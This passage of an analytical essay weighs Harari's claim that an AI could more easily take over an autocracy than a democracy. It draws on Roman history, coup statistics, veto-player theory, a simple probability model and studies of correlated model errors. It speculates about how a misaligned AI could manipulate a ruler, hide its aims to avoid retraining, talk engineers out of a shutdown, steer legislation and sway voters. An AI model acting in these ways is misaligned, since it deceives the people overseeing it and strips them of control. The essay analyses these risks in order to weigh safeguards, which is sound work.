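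Cassius Dio writes in book 58 of his *Roman History* that Tiberius's companions told Sejanus everything the emperor said or did, while nobody told Tiberius what Sejanus was doing. In Dio's account, senators came to treat Sejanus as the real emperor and Tiberius as the ruler of an island.

Tiberius did find out, perhaps from his sister-in-law Antonia, who according to the historian Josephus sent a trusted servant to Capri with a letter. Tiberius did not dare attack Sejanus openly, so he sent Rome contradictory messages. He praised Sejanus in some and denounced him in others, and he announced at times that he was near death and at other times that he was about to return. People began to avoid Sejanus, which showed Tiberius that Sejanus's support was shallower than he had feared.

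In October AD 31 Tiberius secretly gave command of the Guard to another officer, Macro, and sent him to Rome with a letter for the Senate. Macro told Sejanus that the letter would grant him new powers, and Sejanus hurried in to hear it. Macro then sent the guardsmen outside back to their camp with a promise of rewards and replaced them with the night-watch, a separate force of police and firefighters. In the letter, Tiberius discussed other business before ordering Sejanus's arrest, and Sejanus was dead by the end of the day.

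Cassius Dio wrote nearly two centuries after these events, and he reports that a huge snake leapt out of a statue of Sejanus. Tacitus, the better historian, also covered Sejanus's fall, but that part of his work is lost. Edward Champlin, a modern historian of Rome, questions whether Sejanus conspired against Tiberius. If Sejanus did not, Tiberius killed a loyal minister on suspicion, and whoever encouraged the suspicion was manipulating him too.

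Either way, the story supports Harari's point about access. Sejanus held enormous power for about five years, largely because information reached Tiberius through him. Many senators could see this before Tiberius could, but they had more to gain by flattering Sejanus than by warning Tiberius. One-man rule gave Sejanus his opportunity and also delayed Tiberius in discovering what he was doing.

Sejanus's death is harder to reconcile with the argument, because Tiberius could still send a letter that Sejanus did not read and call on an armed force that Sejanus did not command. An AI that handled the emperor's correspondence and the army's appointments would have known about Macro's promotion in advance. But it would also have lacked some of Sejanus's protection. Cassius Dio reports that Tiberius kept ships ready for his own escape because he feared the Guard would fight for its commander. Soldiers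 have less reason to fight for a program that has never paid or promoted them, though an AI that ran the payroll might give them more.

Tiberius seems to have learned from the experience. Tacitus writes in *The Annals* that he later rebuked a senator for proposing better theatre seats for the Guard's veterans, insisting that soldiers should receive orders and rewards only from the emperor. But even with Sejanus gone, Tiberius still needed someone to command the Guard, and he left Macro in the job. Some ancient writers accuse Macro of hastening Tiberius's death in AD 37.

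### How autocrats lose power

Modern data offer a better test than the history of Roman emperors. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counts 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a regular procedure, such as an election or a vote of a ruling body. He could establish how 303 of them lost office. Regime insiders removed 205 (68%), popular uprisings removed 32, and foreign intervention removed 16. Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, and assassins killed 20.

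Svolik calls all 205 insider removals coups because he uses the word for any forced removal by an insider, with or without soldiers, such as Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader in 1964. Other datasets give different figures. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports that in Archigos, a dataset of world leaders, coups account for more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015, while a dataset devoted to coups records 245 removals between 1950 and 2024.

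Harari is therefore right about whom autocrats should fear. But these figures measure how often insiders remove a ruler, whereas an AI that followed Harari's plan would keep the ruler in place. Svolik's 303 cases would not include a dictator who let an adviser make every decision and then died of natural causes. Nobody has a comparable count of rulers who were controlled by someone else.

The figures also weaken the premise that controlling the ruler is enough. If insiders can remove a ruler, they can remove one who is under the influence of an AI. Generals and ministers who realised that the AI was deciding their promotions and arrests would have a strong motive to do so, even if they knew nothing about AI safety.

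Whether a ruler's allies could act against him depends on how far he has already weakened them. Svolik distinguishes between contested autocracies, where the ruler's allies can still credibly threaten a rebellion, and established autocracies, where the ruler has gathered so much power that they no longer can. Allies seldom overthrow established autocrats. A foreign invasion brought down Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi, and Joseph Stalin died of a stroke. Coups are more frequent in military regimes, where fellow officers keep the means to remove a leader.

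Established autocracy is the fullest form of personalist rule. Its rulers have proved unusually good at controlling subordinates, so they might be harder for an AI to capture than Harari supposes. But they gained that control by removing or weakening everyone able to resist them, so if an AI did win such a ruler's trust, hardly anyone would be left to overrule it.

### The advice an autocrat receives

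People who depend on a ruler's favour have reason to hide bad news, especially if the ruler is dangerous. In March 2022, American and British officials said that Putin's advisers were afraid to tell him the truth about the war in Ukraine. These officials were not neutral, since their governments opposed the invasion, but their claim fits Russia's apparent expectation of a quick victory.

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2011) gives one reason autocrats may put up with poor advice. In their model, a competent adviser is more dangerous because he can better judge which plots against the ruler are likely to succeed, and so when to join one. Rulers, especially weak ones, therefore prefer mediocre advisers who will stay loyal.

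An AI seems to offer a way out of this trade-off between competence and loyalty. It may be more competent than any minister, and it has no relatives, home province or regiment to support it against the ruler. A ruler who would never promote a brilliant general might therefore think it safe to rely on an AI. This would be a serious mistake if the AI is misaligned, and autocrats are more tempted to make it than elected leaders, who can appoint talented people without fearing a coup.

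Research on autocrats' decisions indirectly supports the idea that personalist rulers are badly advised. Jessica Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) found that personalist regimes started more military disputes than civilian regimes in which a party elite could hold the leader to account, and that those party regimes were about as cautious as democracies. Frightened advisers may be part of the explanation, but personalist rulers also have less to fear from failure, and the violent people who tend to win personal power may be more willing to fight.

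Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace apply the information problem to AI in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. An AI learns from data, and in an autocracy censorship and fear distort the data, so AI may mislead a ruler who hopes to use it to understand the country without relying on frightened officials. Suppose people stop complaining online about a governor because the police arrest anyone who does. An AI trained on their posts may rate the governor as popular. The ruler promotes him, other governors copy his methods, and the next batch of data contains even fewer complaints. In a democracy, a newspaper investigation or a lost election can break this loop, although Farrell, Newman and Wallace think AI also harms democracies by worsening polarisation.

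Harari similarly argues in the *Noema* interview that what he calls a "Leninist AI" would have no mechanism to correct its mistakes, even though it could process far more information than Soviet planners could, which might make centralised rule more efficient.

A loop of this kind could ruin a country even if the AI does not seek power and people remain in charge throughout, because they trust a faulty model that nobody dares to question. It also makes a takeover more likely by depriving the ruler of independent evidence that would reveal an AI is lying. A ruler who has heard for years that every province is content has little reason to doubt an AI that reports the same thing.

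### How a ruler might resist an AI

Long-lasting autocrats have practice controlling people they don't trust. Many split their security services so that each watches the others, and move officials to new posts before they can build a following. Others keep the army weak. Svolik's example is Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who took power in Tunisia in a 1987 coup and then kept his military small and poorly equipped. A ruler could treat AI the same way by buying systems from several suppliers, limiting each system's access to information and replacing them often.

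Splitting the security services works because each service gains by exposing another's plots. Two AI systems might have no such rivalry, particularly if their developers had built them from the same underlying model. A ruler who could not judge their answers would also have to trust somebody else to do it. Such defences can also reduce performance. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) finds that rulers who organise their armies to prevent coups often make them worse at fighting. A ruler who hid most of the government's activity from a powerful AI would likewise lose much of the AI's value.

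Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that punishment might not help at all. He says that no state can try or jail an AI agent, and that loyalty to a nation or party cannot motivate one. AI agents may also relocate or multiply faster than police can follow. He therefore expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. This supports Harari's point about terror but not his contrast with democracy, because Veitch thinks democratic institutions are equally unable to hold autonomous AI to account. He argues that these institutions have never managed to control concentrated economic power, and that AI will be harder to control.

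Veitch overstates the point about punishment. A state can delete or retrain an AI it controls, and an AI with goals would have reason to avoid this. The threat might keep a misaligned AI obedient for a while, but it would also give the AI a reason to hide its aims, as the threat of execution does for a disloyal minister.

A better reply to Harari is that a dictator can shut down an AI quickly because he has fewer people to convince than an elected government does. But this helps only if he wants to shut it down, and in Harari's scenario the AI has persuaded him not to. He also needs people to carry out the order, and they may refuse. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator, ordered his security forces to disperse a crowd in Bucharest. When protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest. Engineers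 might also refuse to shut down an AI if they believed its warnings about a shutdown.

In remarks reproduced in archive.tw's *Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari says that this kind of AI takeover lacks only enough trust in the algorithm among "the people higher up". Some rulers may never trust an AI that much. Putin, for example, has said that he does not own a smartphone. But he still reads briefings, and an aide may have written them with the help of an AI.

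Suspicious people also distrust some people more than others. Tiberius suspected much of the Roman elite but trusted Sejanus, who encouraged those suspicions. Watching subordinates is one of the most obvious uses of AI for a dictator, so distrust of people may make a ruler more dependent on AI. Participants in the persuasion experiments had no reason to fear that a colleague might kill them, so the experiments cannot show whether paranoia makes someone easier or harder to manipulate.

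### One ruler and one party

Harari usually speaks of dictatorships in general, but his argument fits rule by one person much better than rule by a party. China's highest decision-making body, the Politburo Standing Committee, has seven members. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning over any one person, and that the members decide independently. The AI would have a 30% chance of capturing a sole ruler but only about a 13% chance of winning over a majority of the committee.

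A more persuasive AI would reverse this result. If it had a 70% chance of persuading each person, it would capture a sole ruler 70% of the time and a majority of the seven about 87% of the time. Majority voting therefore makes a weak manipulator less likely to succeed and a strong one more likely. Requiring all seven to agree would reduce the strong manipulator's chance of getting a decision through to about 8%. But if shutting down the AI also required unanimity, the AI could prevent it by winning over a single member.

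Committee members are not really independent, because they read many of the same reports and pay close attention to what the most powerful member wants. If all seven relied on one AI, or if six always followed the seventh, the committee would be little harder to capture than one person.

China's leaders have deferred to one man more in some periods than in others. Svolik explains that regular meetings, agreed rules and term limits can restrain an autocrat by letting colleagues see when the leader is trying to take more power. He argues that such institutions restrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led China from 1989 to 2012, because the coalitions around them were evenly balanced. They did not restrain Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping, whose personal following exceeded anyone else's. On this account, a party's rules bind its leader only while his colleagues can remove him for breaking them.

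Svolik published his book in 2012, the year Xi Jinping became party leader. Since then China has abolished presidential term limits, Xi has begun a third term as party leader, and the party has expelled many senior generals, including two former defence ministers. China is therefore a weaker example of collective rule than it was under Hu, and Harari's argument applies to it more strongly.

The argument that rule by one person is easier to capture still applies less strongly to China than to a state run by one man and his relatives. The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members, and its ministries, provinces and army contain many officials who would lose authority if an AI took over their decisions. They could withhold data, delay orders or warn one another. But resisting an AI that Xi trusted might look like resisting Xi. Each official would have to judge whether others would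 join in, and an AI that monitored their communications could find the first few who tried.

Harari's argument is convincing for an AI of moderate ability when a personalist ruler relies heavily on the AI and has already removed everyone who could object. An attempt to take control would be more likely to succeed there, and people who noticed it would be less likely to speak up. Where party leaders can still remove one another, the AI would have to win over or deceive more people, some of whom would have the motive and means to stop it. A superintelligence that could persuade almost anyone would benefit much less from power being held by a single ruler.

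## Whether divided power protects a democracy

Harari told Spotmedia that Congress, the courts, state governors, the media, large companies and campaigning organisations might resist an AI that had won over an American president. Only some of them could stop a president's order. Congress can refuse to pass a law, and a court can forbid the government to act on one. A newspaper can't block an order, but it can warn those who can. A governor commands a state's police but no federal agency.

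### What a veto protects

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis bases a theory of government on each country's veto holders. A constitution creates some of them, such as the president, the House of Representatives and the Senate in the United States. Others are the parties in a governing coalition. A proposal succeeds only if every veto holder prefers it to the existing policy. Fewer proposals therefore succeed where there are many veto holders, where they disagree strongly with one another, and where each is internally united.

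On this count the United States and Italy have many veto holders, while Britain and Greece have one. A country can therefore be democratic without dividing power much. A British prime minister with a loyal majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law, and an AI that had won over the leaders of the governing party would face few formal obstacles. But the party can also remove its leader quickly, as the Conservatives did twice in 2022.

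Vetoes protect existing policy, whether it is good or bad. In Tsebelis's example, having many veto holders keeps budget deficits high in Italy, where high deficits are usual, and low in Switzerland, where low ones are. Many veto holders could similarly make it hard to give legal authority to an AI that has no official role, and hard to remove that authority once ministries depend on the AI. A law to disconnect the system might need approval from the House, the Senate and the president, and the AI could block it by winning over any one of them.

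Tsebelis also explains how someone can gain influence without changing anybody's mind. An agenda setter, who makes take-it-or-leave-it proposals to the veto holders, can choose the proposal it likes best among those they would all accept. An AI that drafted a government's bills and budget options could do this quietly. Divided power gives some protection, because each additional veto holder with different views reduces the number of acceptable proposals the AI can choose from.

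In the *Noema* interview, Harari puts more weight on what he calls self-correcting mechanisms, which let a society find and undo its rulers' mistakes. Voters lend power to a leader for a few years and can then give it to somebody else. He adds that elections alone are not enough. In Russia and Venezuela, people elected leaders who took control of the courts and the media and then kept holding elections they were sure to win.

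Elections might also fail to correct a mistake about AI, even with free courts and a free press. Voters can dismiss a president who trusted a bad adviser, but the next president may inherit the same software and contracts, and officials who no longer know how to work without the software. An election would help if one of the candidates proposed to remove the software and could run the government without it.

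### A simple model of vetoes

The calculation for a seven-member committee, which also used invented numbers, extends to any number of veto holders. If an AI must win over all *n* of them, and has the same independent probability *p* of winning over each one, its chance of success is *p*ⁿ, compared with *p* against a single ruler.

If an AI has a 10% chance of winning over each of five veto holders, its chance of winning over all five is 1 in 100,000. At 50% each, its chance is about 3%, a sixteenth of what it would be against a single ruler. But at 99% each, its chance is 95%, so dividing power gives hardly any protection.

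Veto holders, like committee members, are not really independent. Let *c* be the probability that all the veto holders stand or fall together, as if they were one person. The AI's chance of success is then

*cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

If *c* is 0.3 and *p* is 0.5, the AI's chance is 17%, more than five times the figure for independent veto holders. At *p* = 0.1 the proportional increase is far greater, from 0.001% to 3%. The AI's chance can't fall below *cp*, however many veto holders there are. When *p* is 0.5, doubling their number to ten would reduce the AI's chance only from 17% to 15%, while reducing *c* to 0.1 instead would reduce it to 8%.

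James Madison wrote in 1788, in a passage Tsebelis quotes, that two legislative chambers make a corrupt agreement less likely "in proportion to the dissimilarity of the two bodies". Political parties often reduce this dissimilarity. When one party holds the presidency and both chambers, and its members fear their leader or their leader's voters, the three veto holders may act much like one. AI could make officials' judgements more alike, but politicians could already fail together before AI existed.

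The calculation changes completely if the AI needs only one ally. Suppose that any one of *m* people or organisations could give the AI what it wants, and that they decide independently. Its chance of success is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

With five of them and *p* = 0.1, this probability is 0.41, about four times the AI's chance against a single ruler. Dividing such a power among more people makes the country less safe. If they tended to all resist the AI or all fail to, that would help a little here, because the AI would have fewer separate chances. With *c* = 0.3, its probability of success would fall from 0.41 to 0.32.

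| Chance of winning over each (*p*) | One ruler | All of five, independent | All of five, *c* = 0.3 | Any one of five, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | almost 1 |

The model leaves out, among other things, that some veto holders are easier to persuade than others, and that an AI could start with the easiest and use that person's support to win over the next. Nobody knows *p* or *c* for any real government. But the model does show that it matters whether a dangerous decision needs everyone's consent or only one person's, and whether the people who must consent would make the same mistake.

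### Powers that one person or company holds

The clearest example of undivided power in the United States is the president's authority to order the use of nuclear weapons without the agreement of Congress or the defence secretary. Officers may refuse an unlawful order, but they might have only minutes to decide, and they are trained to carry out an order once they have confirmed that it is genuine. An AI that convinced a president that enemy missiles were on their way could start a nuclear war without having to persuade anyone else. For this decision, the United States is as exposed as a dictatorship in which one person controls the weapons.

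Officials sometimes create a veto that the law does not provide. In 1974, as the Watergate scandal was ending Richard Nixon's presidency, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. Such a precaution works only if somebody notices that the president's judgement has changed. Nixon's distress was plain to the people around him, but a president who relied on a persuasive AI might seem calm and unusually well informed.

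A president can also direct federal agencies and declare a national emergency without asking Congress. Congress can pass a resolution to end the emergency, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 majorities in the House and the Senate voted to end an emergency Donald Trump declared at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House did not have the votes to override him. If an AI had caused such a declaration, it would have needed the support of only the president and a little over a third of one chamber to keep the emergency in force.

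Removing a president is harder still. The Senate can convict an impeached president only by a two-thirds vote, and it has tried three presidents, one of them twice, and convicted none. The Twenty-fifth Amendment lets the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet suspend a president who cannot do the job, but if the president disputes this, two-thirds of both chambers must vote to uphold the suspension. An AI adviser could help the president write a convincing objection. A manipulated president whom other institutions resist, as in Harari's scenario, might therefore stay in office for years and keep every power that needs nobody else's consent.

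Private AI laboratories are another exception to divided power. A company does not need a vote in Congress to train a more capable model, have the model write its code or give the model access to its servers. If any one of several laboratories could build an AI that escapes control, the last column of the table applies, with *p* as the chance that a given laboratory does so. Five careful laboratories could together be more dangerous than one that is equally careful, and competition might also make each of them less careful.

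This danger also exists outside democracies, since China has several companies building advanced AI too. The difference between the two countries depends on whether each government can restrain its companies, and having many veto holders could delay a law to do so. But a democracy's courts, journalists and legislators could still matter after a laboratory had lost control of its AI, when the AI tried to use its freedom to gain political power.

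Employees are an informal check on a laboratory, because a reckless project needs many people, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, expects this check to weaken. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she describes companies laying off staff and replacing them with AI systems loyal to a few people at the top. She mainly worries that those few people will gain too much power. But if the AI systems only appeared to be loyal, the company would also have lost the employees most likely to notice the deception.

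### Whether the checks would fail together

If a president, a congressional committee and a judge all consult AI, the value of *c* depends partly on whether their AI systems make the same mistakes. Different companies make the leading models, but research suggests that this provides much less independence than one would hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one dataset of 71 models, each multiple-choice question had three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but accurate models also tended to share mistakes when they came from different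 companies. Officials who each chose the best system available might therefore end up with systems that make similar mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation, similar to the *p*ⁿ model, in which 20 firms use AI to rank the same job applicants and each firm interviews the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, the chance that all 20 firms would reject a given applicant would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a model chosen at random from a varied set, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. The 20 decisions therefore gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances. A few applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so some of these shared rejections may have been correct, in which case the simulation overstates how often the models failed together.

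Shared mistakes also make it harder for one AI to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the answers of others, it inflated the scores of less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A court that used AI to review the work of an agency's AI could have the same problem.

Forecasts of real events show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of events in 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell together perfectly. Spiro cites earlier research that found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from other studies, and because some of the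 correlation comes from the questions themselves, since a surprising event gives everyone who thought it unlikely a large error in the same direction. The three models are also old. Still, a president and a senator who had consulted different models in this experiment would have learned little by comparing the answers.

Some pairs of models are more independent than others. To identify them, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers when combined. Two texts that share many patterns compress to a file only slightly larger than one text would alone. Tieman and Markou adjusted this measure for character frequency and used it to predict which pairs would give the same wrong answers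 on ten unrelated tests.

After subtracting the agreement expected by chance, the most different fifth of model pairs shared wrong answers about half as often as the most similar fifth. The relationship was modest, and even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. Similarity in the meaning of two models' answers predicted almost nothing about their shared errors. Governments still have a practical reason to test combinations of models before relying on them, since a second reviewer with the same weaknesses adds little protection.

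Asking models to disagree may not make them independent. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and language models chose between options, sometimes with a reward for matching other players and sometimes for differing from them. The models were much better than people at choosing the same option and much worse at choosing different ones. This would be a problem for a government that wanted its AI advisers to offer competing views. It might also help misaligned systems act together without exchanging messages.

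*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly warns that AI agents built on similar models could settle on the same strategy without any agreement between them. It wrongly claims that correlated behaviour by humans, by contrast, is always intentional. Depositors in a bank run, for example, behave alike without planning to. Human institutions have never been fully independent of one another, so the extra correlation that AI would bring should be compared with the correlation they already have.

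None of these experiments measures *c* for a government. They tested models on examination questions, forecasts, job applications and simple games, and a shared mistake about chemistry does not mean that two models share a hidden aim. The people who hold vetoes can also disagree with their software. Spiro looked for signs that AI errors had spread to human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards those of the models, but no more than expected if both were approaching the truth. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. A busy legislator with no expertise in the subject might defer more.

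### The same suppliers in every branch

Officials can more easily make the same mistakes if they all use the same few AI products. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) cite an investor's estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought through APIs in late 2025. They argue that societies have survived many shocks because their institutions fail for unrelated reasons, and that relying on a few similar models replaces many people's separate mistakes with errors that those models share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that a fault in one model can affect every application built on it.

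In the United States, all three branches of government can use the same AI suppliers. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which buys goods and services for the federal government, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to the executive, the legislature and the judiciary for $1. Congress and the courts still had to approve its use for themselves. Google offered Gemini to federal agencies for 47 cents each, according to another GSA announcement. The news site FedScoop reported that a federal purchasing scheme also gave state and local governments access to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

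FedScoop reported that by the summer of 2026, millions of federal employees had used these three systems under the cheap introductory deals. GSA then announced a new 27-month ChatGPT agreement starting in October. The president's staff, a Senate committee and a governor's office could therefore all be asking the same model about the same dispute. This doesn't show that they depend on it. A clerk who uses a chatbot to shorten a memo hasn't let it decide the case, and the judge can still read the memo. But if everyone finds a cheap system useful for small tasks, they are likely to give it larger ones.

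*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified reliance on a few AI suppliers as a possible risk to the whole financial system. Each bank may have good reasons for choosing its supplier, but it cannot see from its own records how many other banks have made the same choice. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies the argument to courts. If every court used the most accurate system, each might make fewer mistakes, but all could miss the same mitigating fact or change in the law.

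In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan (2026) argue that critics exaggerate the dangers of using one algorithm everywhere. They mainly discuss hiring, and point out that with 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A single algorithm may also be easier to inspect for bias, because its rankings directly determine who gets hired.

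Their first point doesn't apply to vetoes, because the number of jobs is fixed but the number of officials an AI can mislead is not. Their second point is more useful, since inspectors could examine one government model more thoroughly than 20. But if the inspectors missed a hidden fault, every office would have it.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that using several different algorithms of equal quality has an advantage, because their errors partly cancel out. They reply that someone could combine the algorithms into one system that performs at least as well as the separate ones, though they doubt whether this is practical. In a government, a combined system would also create a single target, because an AI or a person who gained control of it would no longer need to deal with the separate branches.

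A government could instead require its branches to use models that fail in different ways, and to keep enough human staff to work without the models. Chin and colleagues suggest borrowing from the rules for the world's most important banks, which must hold more capital as their importance to the financial system grows. The rules include a top category that regulators keep empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. AI suppliers could face stricter obligations as more institutions came to depend on them. Chin and colleagues also suggest supporting new competitors, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a new company's model might make many of the same mistakes as existing models.

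### Whether human checks are too slow

Hadshar told Qureshi that today's checks and balances developed over centuries "to work at human speeds and human capability levels". She doubts they will still work when an organisation can command a vast workforce of fast AI systems. A court that takes a year to decide whether an AI may run a public service might rule after officials have forgotten how to run it themselves.

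An AI's speed weakens some checks more than others. If an action needs the Senate's approval, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a senator still has to wait for the vote. Speed helps the AI most against checks that come after the action, such as elections, lawsuits and newspaper investigations. Speed also helps if the AI can avoid asking for permission, for example by acting through a private company or under an emergency order.

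Democratic institutions can also move quickly when they have to. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled on the publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, 17 days after the *New York Times* began printing them. In 2008 Congress took about two weeks to approve $700 billion to rescue the financial system, even though the House first voted the plan down. In both cases, people agreed that the matter was urgent and understood roughly what they had to decide. An AI that wanted to delay a response could try to prevent that agreement or understanding.

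Hadshar also argues that exercising power has always required the cooperation of many people. Anyone trying to stage a coup, invade a country or run a company like Amazon has to find others willing to help, which limits how extreme the project can be. These helpers have no formal veto, but together they can block a project by refusing to take part. If AI can do their work, this limit disappears.

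*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) describes how this might happen inside a government office. In a traditional agency, an executive who wants to abuse the rules on a large scale has to persuade many officials to interpret them selectively and give consistent reasons. Some officials will refuse or reveal what they were asked to do. If the agency uses a language model to review cases, the executive can resubmit a request until it passes and learn which wording the system accepts. Peterson uses a formal model to show that clearer, more standard procedures can prevent open violations while making hidden ones easier.

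Peterson writes about human leaders, but an AI with access to the same office could learn the boundary too, and test it far more often. Under the old system, it might have had to win over dozens of officials who did not all think alike, but under the new one it would only have to satisfy a single review process, perhaps one running on a model similar to itself. The number of veto holders in the constitution would be the same in both cases.

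One reply is to give the institutions faster tools of their own. Hadshar favours ensuring that several branches of government have access to the best AI systems, and building AI that helps people make sense of events. She also hopes that AI could help large numbers of citizens coordinate, so that a majority could respond to a threat more quickly. These measures might well reduce the problem of speed. But she also expects journalists and judges to have little choice but to use AI, because nobody will be able to keep up with the flow of information without it. If they all use similar systems, the tools that make them faster will also raise *c*. A fast AI adviser would protect Congress from the president's AI only to the extent that the two systems would not be wrong, or disloyal, at the same time.

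Hadshar sees private companies as another possible check, since a company might disable its AI if a government tried to use it to seize power. The same ability would let the company interfere with a legitimate government. Inspecting AI models for secret loyalties could prevent that interference, but could also remove the company's means of stopping an abusive government. The case for inspection is stronger for an AI takeover, because inspectors would need to find any hidden loyalty that the AI's makers had not intended.

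### Persuading the public and buying influence

In a democracy, an AI could speak directly to many voters, or persuade them that a politician who wants to shut it down is lying. Harari told Spotmedia that democracy is a conversation and that it collapses if most of the voices belong to bots. An autocracy that censors the internet can keep many foreign bots away from its citizens, but a misaligned AI that ran the censorship would control what everyone read.

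The modest effects measured in persuasion experiments could be enough to decide a close election. In 2020 Joe Biden's combined margin in the three closest states he won was about 43,000 votes, and losing all three would have produced a tie in the Electoral College. But opponents would also be using AI to persuade voters, and some of the effects would cancel out. If the AI's preferred candidate won, the courts, the states and much of Congress could still limit the AI's power. The AI would gain more from the victory if party loyalty already led the president and the majority in Congress to act together.

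Money is another legal way to gain influence. In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier notes that Americans spent $14.5 billion on the 2020 presidential and congressional elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, began in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. People decide how that fund spends its money, and lobbying for light regulation is not an attempt at a takeover. But an AI that controlled or advised a rich company could legally use the same methods. It would not have to persuade legislators that AI should govern, because persuading enough of them to postpone a safety bill until after the next election might suffice.

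Schneier points out that democratic government has always relied on conflict between selfish interests, even though this is expensive and wasteful. Technology companies are unlikely to agree on everything, and banks, trade unions and churches have lobbyists too. This competition protects a democracy as long as these groups pursue different ends and choose their own arguments. If they all asked similar AI systems what to demand, legislators might hear the same opinion from 50 organisations and mistake it for a broad consensus.

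Harari's own remedy is to ban counterfeit people, as counterfeit money is banned. Bots could still speak, but they would have to disclose that they were bots. He answers the free speech objection by saying that only humans have that right. Such a law would help voters judge how many of their fellow citizens really held an opinion. It would do less about an AI that people knowingly chose to trust, since in some of the experiments that found AI persuasive, participants knew they were talking to an AI. Rivals would also find it hard to answer what such an AI said in private conversations. The other party sees a false television advertisement the same evening, but a chatbot can tell each of a million people something different, and journalists might never see any of it.

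## How AI could change the form of government itself

The comparison so far has treated each country's form of government as fixed, but AI may change it before any AI is capable of a takeover. In the invented example from the first section, a democracy had a 4.75% risk of takeover and an autocracy 9.9%. If there is a 40% chance that the democracy will have become an autocracy by the time a dangerous AI exists, its risk rises to about 6.8% (0.6 × 4.75% + 0.4 × 9.9%). The change could be gradual and unplanned, or a small group could use AI to seize power.

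### When a state stops needing its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why governments serve their citizens. The first is that citizens vote, petition and protest. The second is that the state needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters more, although its importance is hard to see because no state has ever managed without its people. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, they trace the growth of responsive government partly to this need. Dictators also need people, since even a totalitarian state must staff its secret police.

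AI could remove these needs one at a time, beginning with taxes on work. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

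Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* reflects how sensitive the taxable labour base is. If we set *ε* at 1 for illustration, a labour share of 60% gives a maximum of 37.5% of GDP, a share of 20% gives about 17%, and a share of 5% gives under 5%. A government in that last position would have to rely on taxes from AI companies and their customers, and would lose less money by neglecting everyone else.

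A government can't treat the population too badly while its soldiers and police come from that population, because they may refuse orders or stand aside while somebody else overthrows the government. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints. AI could also draft laws and help decide court cases, and citizens might eventually need their own AI to understand what the law requires.

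Elections could continue and ministers could still take office by winning them, but they might ask an AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law meant. If crime fell and public services improved, voters would have little reason to object. Kulveit and colleagues expect officials to adopt AI because it is cheaper and more predictable than human staff, and because rival states are adopting it.

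In this account, an AI takeover could happen without any AI being misaligned or trying to take control, if people eventually could not overrule the systems that governed them. The formula in the first section would put this risk at zero, because it multiplies the chance of an attempt by the chance that the attempt succeeds.

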